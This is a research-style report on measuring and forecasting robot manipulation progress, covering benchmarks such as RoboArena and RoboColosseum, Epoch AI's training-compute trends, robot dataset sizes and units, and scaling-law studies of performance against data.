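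In *PolaRiS* (2025), Jain, Zhang and colleagues turned short videos of real rooms into simulated scenes. In six matched environments, they ran each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated performance averaged 0.9 and was never below 0.81. LIBERO scores predicted the same policies' real performance poorly, because nearly all the scores fell between 90% and 95% while real performance ranged from low to high.

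PolaRiS first required brief extra training of the policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without it, the correlation was too low to rank the policies, mainly because small visual differences between the real and simulated scenes hurt their performance. The method may also not work for every policy. *SimFoundry* reports that most policies performed poorly in PolaRiS, particularly on tasks that involved fine-tuning on real data.

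These studies also compare very few policies. RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a real-world benchmark, but a random ordering would match one time in 24. Jain and colleagues also compared four policies, and with only four, unrelated scores would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in 20. Agreement in all six environments makes a coincidence less likely, though the same policies appear in each.

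Correlation also determines how many hardware trials simulation can save when researchers measure a single policy. The correction method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* amounts to

estimated real score = average simulated score + average (real − simulated) in paired trials

If a policy averages 70% across the simulated scenes but scores 10 points lower on the robot than in simulation in the paired scenes, the estimate is 60%. This improves on using real trials alone only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation must be above 0.5. This correlation is between one policy's real and simulated scores across objects and starting positions, so a high correlation in PolaRiS does not guarantee that the method will reduce the number of real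 trials needed.

The researchers tested the method with 60 paired trials of pick-and-place tasks. It saved just over 25% of the hardware trials when the correlation was 0.72, and just over 20% when it was 0.59. The 0.59 correlation depended heavily on one difficult starting position. When the team left that position out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was hard, but not the smaller differences among the others. Extra simulation cannot make up for this, because the paired trials limit how precise the estimate can be.

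### RoboArena and RoboColosseum

RoboArena, by Atreya and colleagues, requires matching conditions only within each comparison of two policies, not across laboratories. Evaluators at seven academic institutions use the same type of robot but choose their own tasks and scenes. For each comparison, a central server assigns two policies at random without identifying them. The evaluator arranges the objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, picks a winner and explains the choice.

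The first RoboArena study covered seven policies and 612 pairwise comparisons. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 rollouts in all. The pairwise ranking agreed better with this exhaustive ranking than a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This check favored RoboArena because the exhaustive ranking used the same tasks and scenes. π0-FAST was the strongest policy in the study, but by December 2025 Jain and colleagues were describing π0.5 as the leader on this robot.

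RoboColosseum, which published its first results in November 2026, applies the same idea to more kinds of robot. The National University of Singapore, Hugging Face, the Singapore Embodied AI Centre and BitRobot founded it, and it employs up to 30 full-time operators. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, they ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. The comparisons covered five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models.

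Without training for the particular task, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category, such as stacking or opening and closing. Success averaged 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. In 901 comparisons with a vision-language-action model, general-purpose models made more progress in 394 and less in 265. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by 12.1 points of progress and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5.

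Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned the five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded at the same site and on the same robot as the test. They then ran each model 25 times per task. The best average success rates were 82.4% on a low-cost arm, 84.0% on a Franka research arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks. Performance before fine-tuning poorly predicted performance afterwards. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five models before fine-tuning and first afterwards.

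### Test stations, remote services and contests

Another way to standardise tests is to run every policy on the same robot. AutoEval uses fine-tuned models to judge whether each rollout succeeded and to reset the scene, so no person has to do either job, but any mistakes in this automatic judging directly affect the score. Remote services such as TOTO and the Real Robot Challenge let researchers submit policies to shared robots, and RoboColosseum has pledged 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners. Atreya and colleagues point out that central facilities usually limit testing to a narrow set of tasks.

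Contests have the same limitation, and many take place only on a particular date. Any company can attempt the Robot Olympics, a set of everyday challenges, with its own robots. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model for the tasks and averaged a success rate of about 52%. That result is useful for showing what one company could do with preparation, but the average depends heavily on which chores are included, because they are few and very different.

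### The lack of a long-running series

None of these benchmarks yields a comparable series over several years. LIBERO comes closest, but its scores rose from about 76% to 98% and then had nowhere to go. Its successors start again from low scores, so joining them into one chart would make robots appear to get worse. Even for a single policy, π0.5, results depend on the test, the preparation and the robot:

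| Test of π0.5 | Training for the tested tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Yes | 97.7% |
| RoboColosseum, two-armed robot | Yes | 93.6% |
| RoboColosseum, Franka arm | Yes | 84.0% |
| RoboColosseum, humanoid | Yes | 0% |
| RoboLab | No | 28.0% |
| RoboColosseum, open tasks | No | 13% or less in every category |

A company could therefore report a large improvement by fine-tuning for a test that earlier policies took without fine-tuning. Changing the robot also makes results hard to compare over time. The humanoid's tasks differed from those of the other robots, however, so its body may not be the only reason it scored zero. Sometimes researchers stop using a task. The 0.4-radian threshold for turning a cube has stayed the same for years, but Abuelsamen finds that newer work has largely dropped that task.

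RoboArena and RoboColosseum could eventually provide a series, but they began publishing results only in 2025 and 2026. Their evaluators can also choose harder tasks as robots improve. This keeps the comparisons informative, but the raw success rate could stay flat for years while robots became much more capable. RoboColosseum addresses this by estimating ability and difficulty separately:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

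On RoboColosseum's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a policy that gained 400 points would go from a 10% success rate to about 53% on the same task. Comparing ratings across years requires a link between the old trials and the new ones. RoboColosseum's 5,699 comparisons used 5,699 different tasks, so the most reliable link would be to keep testing some old policies alongside the new ones. That would take several hundred physical comparisons each time. Nguyen and colleagues needed 400 to 500 to reproduce about 90% of the pairwise order in their full ranking, even when they concentrated on the most uncertain pairs.

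## How much compute and data robot models are trained on

Robot performance has no long-running data series, but the inputs to robot models are better documented. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of manipulation models back to 2018, and developers usually publish some measure of their data. Both have grown quickly, but the rate depends on what one counts, because much of the compute went into models of text and video, and much of the newest data doesn't come from robots.

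### Epoch AI's compute inventory

Epoch AI gathered robot models from public lists of robotics papers, two robotics experts and its own database of AI models. It kept only those tested on a real-world manipulation task, and was able to estimate the training compute of 26. Of these, 14 ranked among the five largest to date when they appeared. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those 14 models' compute over time.

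The line rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, a factor of about 85,000 in 7.58 years. The yearly growth is therefore

(2.3 × 10²⁴ / 2.7 × 10¹⁹)^(1/7.58) ≈ 4.5

which means a doubling about every five and a half months.

Epoch AI made the same top-five selection from AI models of every kind. On 6 August 2025, the training compute trend line for those frontier models was about 100 times higher than the one for robot models. At 4.5-fold growth a year, robot models would need about three years to grow a hundredfold, but compute for frontier models is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. On those figures, robot models have roughly kept pace with the frontier but have not caught up.

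Epoch AI calculated intervals for the robot line by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to many random resamples of the 14 models. The 90% interval for January 2018 runs from 2.2 × 10¹⁸ to 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of about 160. For August 2025, the upper end is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about five times the central value. These intervals reflect the scatter among the 14 models and how few there are, but they don't account for models missing from the inventory.

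### How well the trend holds up

The recent part of the series looks much flatter than the fitted line. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, took 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP in total to train. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, from June 2025, took 5.8 × 10²³, while the fitted line rises about 17-fold over those 23 months. The largest entry from 2025, an NVIDIA video model that Meta AI fine-tuned to control a robot, took 1.4 × 10²⁴, about 2.5 times as much as RT-2.

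The largest totals in the inventory, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, belong to PaLM-SayCan and Inner Monologue, two 2022 systems built around Google's language model PaLM. Epoch AI calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier because it used a finished language model, with its parameters frozen, as one component. Replacing both systems in the top five with the next-largest models and refitting the published estimates gives growth of about 3.8 times a year and a level of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in August 2025. Frontier models would then use roughly 700 times as much training compute. Growth of about 4.5 times a year fairly describes 2018 to 2025 as a whole, but it isn't a reliable forecast for the next two years.

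Missing models could move the line the other way. Epoch AI left out any model whose compute it could not clearly estimate to within 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, and this excluded most of the works it looked at. One excluded model was Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind built on one of its large general-purpose models and whose total compute could be far above the line. Epoch AI searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger training runs than those it lists.

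### Inherited and robot-specific compute

Whether Gemini Robotics would count as a huge robot model depends on Epoch AI's counting rule. If a model's parameters affect the robot's actions, Epoch AI counts all the training those parameters ever received. RT-2's total therefore includes the training of the vision-language model PaLI-X and of the two earlier models from which Google made it. Epoch AI includes this training because a better backbone can improve the robot's perception and planning.

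The compute spent on the robot task itself is much smaller. Epoch AI separated it out for ten of the 26 models, and the largest figure was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T N1.5. This was roughly a sixth of the model's total, and NVIDIA reached it partly with synthetic and simulated data. Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. This comparison is a better guide to how far robot training could still grow than the 100-fold gap, which compares totals that already include the backbones.

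The rule also leaves out compute that developers use to make training data. NVIDIA used its Cosmos video models to generate data for GR00T N1. The largest of them took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, over 20 times the inventory's total for GR00T N1 itself.

Compute used to train a general model can partly replace compute for robot-specific training. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts video of a robot from its commands. It was built from a general video model with 22 billion parameters. Its predictions matched those of DreamDojo-14B, a large robot world model, after training on about 37 times fewer samples in the first stage and 16 times fewer in the second. The test measured video quality, so it doesn't show that a robot would work equally well with either model.

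### Compute estimates for models of 2026

The inventory ends in mid-2025. For a few later models, published details allow an estimate. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that generate video, sound and robot movements. The Nano version has two halves of about 8 billion parameters each. One half interprets images and text, and NVIDIA started it from the openly available Qwen3-VL. The other, the generator, produces video and movements. NVIDIA trained the generator on 31.05 trillion tokens and then on another 2.4 trillion, and kept the first half frozen during the longer stage. With six operations per parameter and token, the generator's training took about

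6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (33.45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares tokens with one another. This step takes a lot of compute for long video clips. If every clip had filled the maximum sequence of 74,000 tokens, attention would have raised the total to about 6 × 10²⁴. Most clips were shorter, so the true total is between the formula's result and that figure. Epoch AI's line, extended to June 2026, would reach about 8 × 10²⁴. Cosmos 3 Nano falls below it, although counting the compute inherited from Qwen3-VL would narrow the gap.

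Little of this training used action data, which includes the movements of human hands, cars and cameras as well as robots. Action data made up a quarter of the mixture in the second stage. If that share refers to tokens, it accounts for about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of the total. NVIDIA then fine-tuned the model on DROID.

Other papers report the number of chips and the training time. Multiplying these by each chip's rated speed gives an upper limit on the compute used, and 40% of that limit is a reasonable guess at the actual amount. *LAP* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter model for about 50 hours on 64 Google TPU v6e chips, rated at 918 teraflops each. *SelfWAM* (2026), which adapts a 5-billion-parameter video model, reports about 30 hours on 64 NVIDIA A800 chips, rated at 312 teraflops each. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) is unusual in publishing its own FLOP estimates,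 including one for training a single policy on a 4-billion-parameter backbone.

| Training run in 2026 | Basis of estimate | FLOP, excluding the inherited backbone |
|---|---|---|
| One policy in *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* | Paper's own figure | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| *SelfWAM* | Chips and hours | about 9 × 10²⁰ |
| *LAP* | Chips and hours | about 4 × 10²¹ |
| *Cosmos 3* Nano generator | Parameters and tokens | at least 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

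The largest of these training runs used about 45,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Much robot research still uses amounts of compute that a university can afford, so a trend based on the five largest models describes what a few big companies do.

### The growth of robot datasets

The best-known datasets of 2023 and 2024 came from teleoperation. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compiles the reported hours for the main public collections. The remaining figures come from company reports, including Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi.

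| Year | Dataset or model | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | 2,000–3,000 | 22 kinds of robot, pooled from 60 datasets |
| 2024 | DROID | 350 | One type of arm in 564 scenes |
| 2024 | π0 | over 10,000 | Seven robot configurations, mostly private data |
| 2025 | AgiBot World | 2,976 | A fleet of 100 robots |
| 2025 | EgoDex | 829 | Human hands, filmed from a headset |
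| 2025 | GEN-0 | 270,000 | Handheld devices and robots, private |
| 2026 | LingBot-VLA | 20,000 | Robots |
| 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | Handheld grippers |
| 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, second stage | about 10,000 | Mostly robots |
| 2026 | GR00T 2 | 403,000 | First-person human video |
| 2026 | GR00T 2 | 23,500 | Teleoperated robots |

The largest data collection grew about a hundredfold in the two years from Open X-Embodiment to GEN-0. Most of that growth came from developers collecting data from people with cameras and handheld grippers, who were much easier to add than robots. Among models that report robot hours separately, those hours rose from just over 10,000 for π0 in late 2024 to 23,500 for GR00T 2 in November 2026, a factor of about 1.5 a year.

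Some robot data never appears in a model report. In IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, the data supplier Scale AI says it collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in a single year, from teleoperators and from robots that collect data autonomously. Physical Intelligence gives only "tens of thousands of hours" for a later model, π*0.6, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Robot hours could therefore be growing faster than the published totals suggest.

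Large reported totals can also include little robot data. Of the 61,300 hours of action data in *Cosmos 3*, 41,300 come from human hands, 10,000 from driving, 4,600 from camera movement and 5,400 from robots. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) describes a corpus with 3,768 hours of simulation, 2,340 hours of human video and 266 hours from real robots, about 4% of the total.

Some developers use relatively little robot data. SmolVLA, a small open model, was trained on 22,900 recorded episodes, and three other models covered in *Vision-Language-Action Models* had no robot pretraining.

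### Why hours, trajectories and tokens do not convert

Developers count their data in hours, trajectories, timesteps or tokens. A trajectory, or episode, is one continuous recording, usually a single attempt at a task. A timestep is one moment at which the system stored the robot's state.

Converting a number of trajectories into hours requires their average length, which varies widely. In the robot data that *Cosmos 3* breaks down by machine, trajectories average 66 seconds for AgiBot robots and five seconds for Universal Robots arms. A million trajectories would therefore total about 18,000 hours from AgiBot robots but only about 1,400 from Universal Robots arms.

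Counts can differ even for a single dataset. Ma and colleagues report more than a million trajectories and 2,976 hours for AgiBot World, while *Cosmos 3* reports 239,400 episodes and 4,370 hours. The two teams may have used different releases or cut the recordings at different points.

Converting timesteps to hours requires the recording rate, which the two papers below don't give. *H-VLA* (2026) puts Physical Intelligence's own share of π0's pretraining data at 903 million timesteps, which would be about 5,000 hours at 50 steps a second or 12,500 hours at 20. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) gives its robot data as roughly 200 million timesteps.

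Token counts depend even more on the developer's choices. The *Cosmos 3* generator merges every four frames into one and divides the picture into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. An hour of widescreen video at 24 frames a second becomes about 1.3 million tokens at the lowest resolution and 19 million at the highest. A company could therefore increase its token count 15-fold by processing the same footage at the highest resolution instead of the lowest.

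Hours are the least flawed of these units for forecasting, but datasets count them differently. Xiaomi filtered out its robots' idle time, while NVIDIA kept it and reported its length. Public collections also overlap. Being-H0.5, a pool of about 35,000 hours, includes Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot World as well as simulated data, so adding up the published totals counts some recordings several times.

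Differences between robots also make pooled hours harder to use. In *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) note that the same position in a data file can mean different motions on different robots. They converted recordings from 20 families of robot to a common list of joints before training on them together. Pooling doesn't guarantee variety either, since by their count AgiBot World supplies 81% of the robot hours in *Cosmos 3*.

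### What each source of data costs and omits

Teleoperation records exactly what a policy needs, a robot's camera images and the commands that moved it, but it is the slowest method. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) measured about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour for teleoperation, which took two people, and about 45 minutes for one person filming their own hands. The difference in completed episodes was larger, 38 for teleoperation and 214 for filming, because people also finish each task faster by hand than when steering a robot.

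At those rates, 100,000 hours of teleoperation would take about 430,000 person-hours, or more than 200 people working full time for a year. The same amount of human video would take fewer than 70 people. Teleoperation also needs more expensive equipment. Ma and colleagues put even a low-cost ALOHA station at about $20,000, and each new station needs its own operators and maintenance, so costs rise with the hours collected. DROID's 50 collectors took 12 months to gather 350 hours of data.

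Teleoperation data lacks variety because the robots mostly stay in a few prepared rooms and repeat a list of assigned tasks. Ma and colleagues compared two-hour samples of robot recordings and human video. The human video covered a wider range of places, movements and combinations of action and object, and had much less idle time.

People can collect robot training data with a handheld gripper, which is a robot's gripper fitted with a camera. They use it to do ordinary tasks, and the recording shows how the gripper moved through the scene. No robot has to be present, so Xiaomi's collectors could work in homes, shops, factories and outdoors. Describing 100,000 hours of recordings by hand was impractical, so Xiaomi had a vision-language model caption the whole collection, which took about two weeks.

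These recordings leave out the rest of the robot, so they don't show how a particular arm should bend to put the gripper in place, or whether it can reach at all. Xiaomi therefore added a second training stage with about 10,000 hours of data, over 7,200 of them from its own robots. *EgoLive* (2026) says the recording method is also hard to adapt to robot hands with several fingers.

Video of people using their bare hands is even cheaper. Ma and colleagues used video from HumanNet, which has a million hours of human activity collected from the web, so other people had already paid for the filming. Egocentric-100K has about 100,000 hours filmed by 14,228 workers wearing head-mounted cameras, mostly in factories. These videos don't include robot commands, so developers have to estimate the position of the hands in each frame and translate it into the movement a gripper would make. Errors in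 that estimate go into the training data.

Even so, training on human video can work surprisingly well. Ma and colleagues pretrained the same model on 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data, then fine-tuned both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The version pretrained on human video predicted robot movements more accurately, especially on tasks absent from the fine-tuning. However, they had chosen the video for its diversity, so the result is at least as much evidence for varied data as for human data. *EgoLoAF* (2026) compared human and robot data for fine-tuning, using a humanoid. A policy fine-tuned on human demonstrations averaged 73.1 points over four tasks, against 74.4 for one fine-tuned on the same number of teleoperated frames. Only the policy fine-tuned on human demonstrations had information about where hands should touch each object.

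Simulation needs the least labour per hour of data once someone has built the scenes, and it records every command exactly, but it still models contact too inaccurately to replace real recordings. Simulation and generated video replace some human labour with compute, which Epoch AI's totals don't include.

### Why robot models use so little compute

Epoch AI doubts that money or access explains the gap, because many of the strongest manipulation models come from laboratories that also train far larger general-purpose models. It names scarce data as a key constraint, but this is informed opinion based on correspondence with robotics experts and researchers' public comments, not a measurement.

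A rough calculation supports it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 100,000 hours of single-camera video at the highest Cosmos 3 resolution. That makes about 1.9 trillion tokens, and one pass over them takes

6 × 10¹⁰ × (1.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The developer would have to repeat the same recordings more than 4,000 times to use as much compute as Grok 4's training did. A larger model or extra cameras would use more compute per pass, but repetition soon stops helping. Xiaomi's smaller test runs began to overfit, meaning that errors on held-out recordings rose as training continued.

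Generalist AI disagrees, writing that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". In late 2025 it was adding more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week, and its systems could train on 6.85 years of recordings per day, enough to go through its whole 270,000-hour collection in four and a half days. Eight months later, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* still named data as the main bottleneck, with a collection more than a third as large. The disagreement is partly about what counts as enough data, since Generalist AI itself found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, and a company can have plenty of hours without enough good or varied recordings.

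Epoch AI also mentions hardware, without going into detail. One plausible limit is that a policy must respond within a fraction of a second, which discourages very large models. *H-VLA* reports that its own model, with 7.7 billion parameters, took 103 milliseconds per plan, while π0, with 3.3 billion, took 73 on the same graphics card. But MolmoAct2, with 5.5 billion, took 420, so speed doesn't depend only on size. Developers can also train a large model and use it to teach a faster one. Sidorov and colleagues sped up their policy 12.3-fold this way. The need for a fast model therefore doesn't strictly limit training compute.

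A third explanation is that robot developers have no use for a bigger backbone, as Amelia Michael argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026). The backbone has to interpret the instruction and recognise the objects on the table, and small open models can already do both. π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, and the humanoid maker Figure used one with 7 billion. Once the robot has identified the cup, a backbone that is better at language won't help it close its fingers around the cup.

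This fits well for tasks that developers have trained the robot to do, but less well for other tasks. In the RoboColosseum comparisons on open tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 got further on average than the specialised robot models, although success was rare for all of them. Understanding an unfamiliar task may still be part of the bottleneck there.

### Could spare compute bring a sudden gain?

If data is the constraint, robotics has a compute overhang, meaning that more computing capacity exists than developers can yet use well for robot models. Epoch AI suggests that this overhang could lead to faster gains in capability if the constraints ease. Training compute takes three years to grow a hundredfold on the historical trend, but a company that already owns a frontier-scale cluster could make the same jump in one training run once it had data worth training on. Measured by robot-specific compute,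 the possible jump is about 5,000-fold.

The argument holds only if the data constraint eases suddenly, but teleoperated data arrives gradually. At 10,000 hours a week, even Generalist AI would need about six months to double its 2025 collection. Compute would then grow gradually along with the data. The constraint is more likely to ease suddenly if someone finds a way to learn from existing recordings, such as the million hours in HumanNet.

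Cosmos 3 is an early indication of what that might bring, since NVIDIA spent most of the model's compute on ordinary images and video. The resulting policy ranked first on RoboLab and RoboArena when NVIDIA submitted it. In NVIDIA's overview of results, it scored 39.7 on robot control, compared with 28.1 for π0.5. Epoch AI estimates that π0.5 used 6.1 × 10²² FLOP, so Cosmos 3 used at least 26 times as much compute and scored about 12 points higher. This is a moderate improvement, much smaller than the overhang argument allows for. However, the two models also differ in design and data, and one comparison can't establish how quickly performance improves with compute.

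### Michael's argument that frontier models could bypass robot data

Michael describes another way robots could improve suddenly, without larger robot training runs. She argues that a new frontier model currently does little for robots, because robot developers mostly scale up their own models with their own data. A sufficiently capable general-purpose model could change that in two ways. It could control the robot, either directly or by making the decisions and leaving the fast movements to smaller policies. Or it could improve how developers train robot models, by building much more accurate simulations, working out the commands missing from existing video, or inventing better training methods.

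None of these would necessarily require much new recording, so a forecaster who extrapolated from hours of teleoperation could miss the change completely. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* supports part of this argument, claiming that if AI systems discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, the method would probably carry over to real-world tasks, much as human learning evolved for hunting and also works for string theory.

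Michael herself raises the main objection, which is that capable robots may need information nobody has recorded. Collecting it could take years of tedious work, however intelligent the model is. For example, someone has to measure real surfaces before a better simulation of friction can match them. Physical tests would also slow the process, because it takes hundreds of trials to tell two good policies apart. She adds that ordinary training might produce very capable robots first, which would leave little for frontier models to bypass.

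The evidence so far is mixed. General-purpose models can already run a robot through an unfamiliar task, as the RoboColosseum trials showed a few months after Michael's essay, but they are still far too slow for balance or for catching a slipping cup. Michael notes that the motion controllers in humanoids send commands hundreds to thousands of times a second, so for now a frontier model would need a separate fast policy underneath it. The most relevant test of the training route is how much coding agents have helped robotics. By August 2026 they had become very useful in neighbouring fields but had not yet dramatically sped up work on robots, which Michael counted as possible evidence against her own argument.

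## Laboratory studies of robot performance against data

Forecasting a robot's performance from hours of data and FLOP requires measuring how performance changes with them. Several research groups have tried to measure this, mostly by training the same policy on increasing amounts of data and testing each version. Failure rates usually fall roughly as a power law over the range tested, but the exponent can differ more than tenfold between tasks and success criteria.

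### A meta-analysis of 327 papers

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) covers 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models used in robotics. The papers came from surveys, GitHub lists, citations of Open X-Embodiment, newsletters and social media feeds, and papers only about navigation were excluded. Only 13% of the papers reported success rates at more than one scale. Of these, 26 varied the amount of data, 22 varied model size, and one varied training compute.

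One paper often contains many series of results, such as one for each task. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate curve to every series with at least three points:

failure rate = a × input^(−b) + E

Here *E* is the floor, the failure rate that would remain with unlimited input. They kept only the series with an exponent *b* between 0 and 1, which left 131 of the 147 series for data. The exponents for language models come from a 2020 study.

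| Input | Series | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 (0.236–0.317) | 0.217 | 0.076–0.095 |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 (0.155–0.337) | 0.172 | 0.076–0.095 |
| Training compute | 24 | 0.141 (0.093–0.189) | 0.105 | 0.050 |

Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves notably faster with scale than language performance does. From the median exponents, they calculate that "doubling performance", meaning halving the failure rate, takes about 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters or 736 times the compute.

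The individual fits are weak evidence for any particular exponent, because the curve has three adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through any three points that fall and level off. Sartor and Thompson report that power laws explain the data series much better than straight lines do, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93 against 0.60. But a straight line has only two adjustable numbers, and fitting three points perfectly with a three-number curve is no evidence that the curve would predict a fourth.

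Many of the fitted floors are also impossible. In well over half of the data series, *E* is negative, which implies a failure rate below zero once there is enough data. One of the fits, in percentage points, is

failure rate = 162.36 × demonstrations^(−0.10) − 55.8

This gives 73% failures with 10 demonstrations, 47% with 100, and none at roughly 40,000. An exponent of 0.10 on its own means that ten times the data removes 21% of failures, but here going from 10 to 100 demonstrations removes 36%. The 24-fold figure for data leaves out the floor, so it isn't what these fitted curves predict.

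### Do robots improve faster with scale than language models?

The robot exponents describe failure rates, while the language exponents describe loss, which is the error in predicting the next word. A robot's prediction error can fall slowly while its failure rate falls quickly, because an attempt only has to be good enough to count as a success.

Suppose a robot must place a part within 5 millimetres of a line, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. It fails 32% of the time. If the standard deviation shrinks with data at an exponent of 0.1, about the same as for language, ten times the data reduces it to 4.0 millimetres and the failure rate to 21%. Another tenfold increase reduces the failure rate to 11%. The failure rate falls with an exponent of 0.18 over the first tenfold increase and 0.27 over the second, although the robot's precision improves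 with an exponent of 0.1 throughout.

The starting point matters too, because success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. A robot that has learned to reach for an object but not yet to lift it still fails every time, so its measured exponent is zero. Sartor and Thompson found 18 data series in which success was zero at the smallest scale and appeared only at larger ones. The average best result in their collection was 67%, which can't double without exceeding 100%.

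Selection probably raises the exponents further. Sartor and Thompson suggest that researchers tend to report the tasks on which their models succeed, and a team that finds no benefit from extra data has less reason to publish the result. Restricting the exponents to between 0 and 1 removes any series in which more data made the robot worse, although it also removes very steep improvements. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because about a third of the data series come from a single paper on a model called CLIPort and are unlikely to be independent.

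The difference between robot and language models is also much smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The mean data exponent was 0.389 for tasks the robot models had seen in training and 0.155 for unseen tasks, where the median was 0.113. The meta-analysis is good evidence that more data usually helps robots, with diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish that they improve faster with data than language models do.

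### A controlled experiment with new rooms and objects

A single team can avoid many of these problems by collecting all the data itself and changing one factor at a time. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 real-world rollouts. They recorded the demonstrations with handheld grippers and trained a separate policy for each task. Most of the work covered two tasks: pouring from a bottle into a mug (with the cap on, so no water came out) and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

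The researchers ran three experiments for each task. One used 32 objects in one environment, another used one object in 32 environments, and the third used 32 environments with a different object in each. They recorded about 120 demonstrations for each object, environment or pair. They then trained 21 policies per experiment, varying the number of objects, environments or pairs from 1 to 32 and the share of demonstrations used for each from about 3% to 100%.

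All tests used objects or environments that were absent from training. At each starting position, testers ran the 21 policies in random order without knowing which was which. They gave each step of the task up to three points, and each policy's score was the share of available points it earned over 40 rollouts. Lin and colleagues then fitted a power law to the shortfall from a perfect score:

| What varied | Exponent, pouring | Exponent, mouse |
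|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| Environments | 0.844 | 0.466 |
| Both together | 0.579 | 0.683 |

These exponents are much higher than the average in the meta-analysis, which appears to misreport the lowest of them as 0.446. Lin and colleagues measured data by the number of distinct objects and environments, while most of the other studies counted demonstrations.

The team also measured how closely the same policies' predicted movements matched a person's. The exponents for this prediction error ranged from 0.08 to 0.32, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the scores. This difference between the two measures was larger than the gap between robots and language models in the meta-analysis.

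### Variety against quantity

The experiment also shows what happens when the total number of demonstrations stays the same but they come from more places. In the experiment that varied both environments and objects, about 450 demonstrations produced these scores:

| Environment-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Score, pouring | Score, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
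| 8 | about 57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

On the mouse task, spreading the same number of demonstrations over 32 pairs instead of four raised the score from 0.39 to 0.85. Using eight times as many demonstrations of each of the 32 pairs then raised it only to 0.92.

A likely reason is that demonstrations in the same room with the same mouse contain mostly the same information. The policy still learns a little about grasping from the hundredth recording, but nothing about how a mouse looks on a different desk.

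With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, scores stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 total demonstrations. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend about 50 demonstrations per pair for tasks of this difficulty. They also advise using one object per environment, because once they had 16 environments, adding more objects to each made little difference.

They tested this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of rollouts in eight new environments. The towel task was much easier than Midea's, because the towel started flat and already folded several times, and needed only one more fold. With 40 rollouts per task, the Wilson interval for the towel result is about 74–95%. Success was 60% in two of the eight environments and at least 80% in the other six, so the average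 may not predict how well the robot would do in a particular home.

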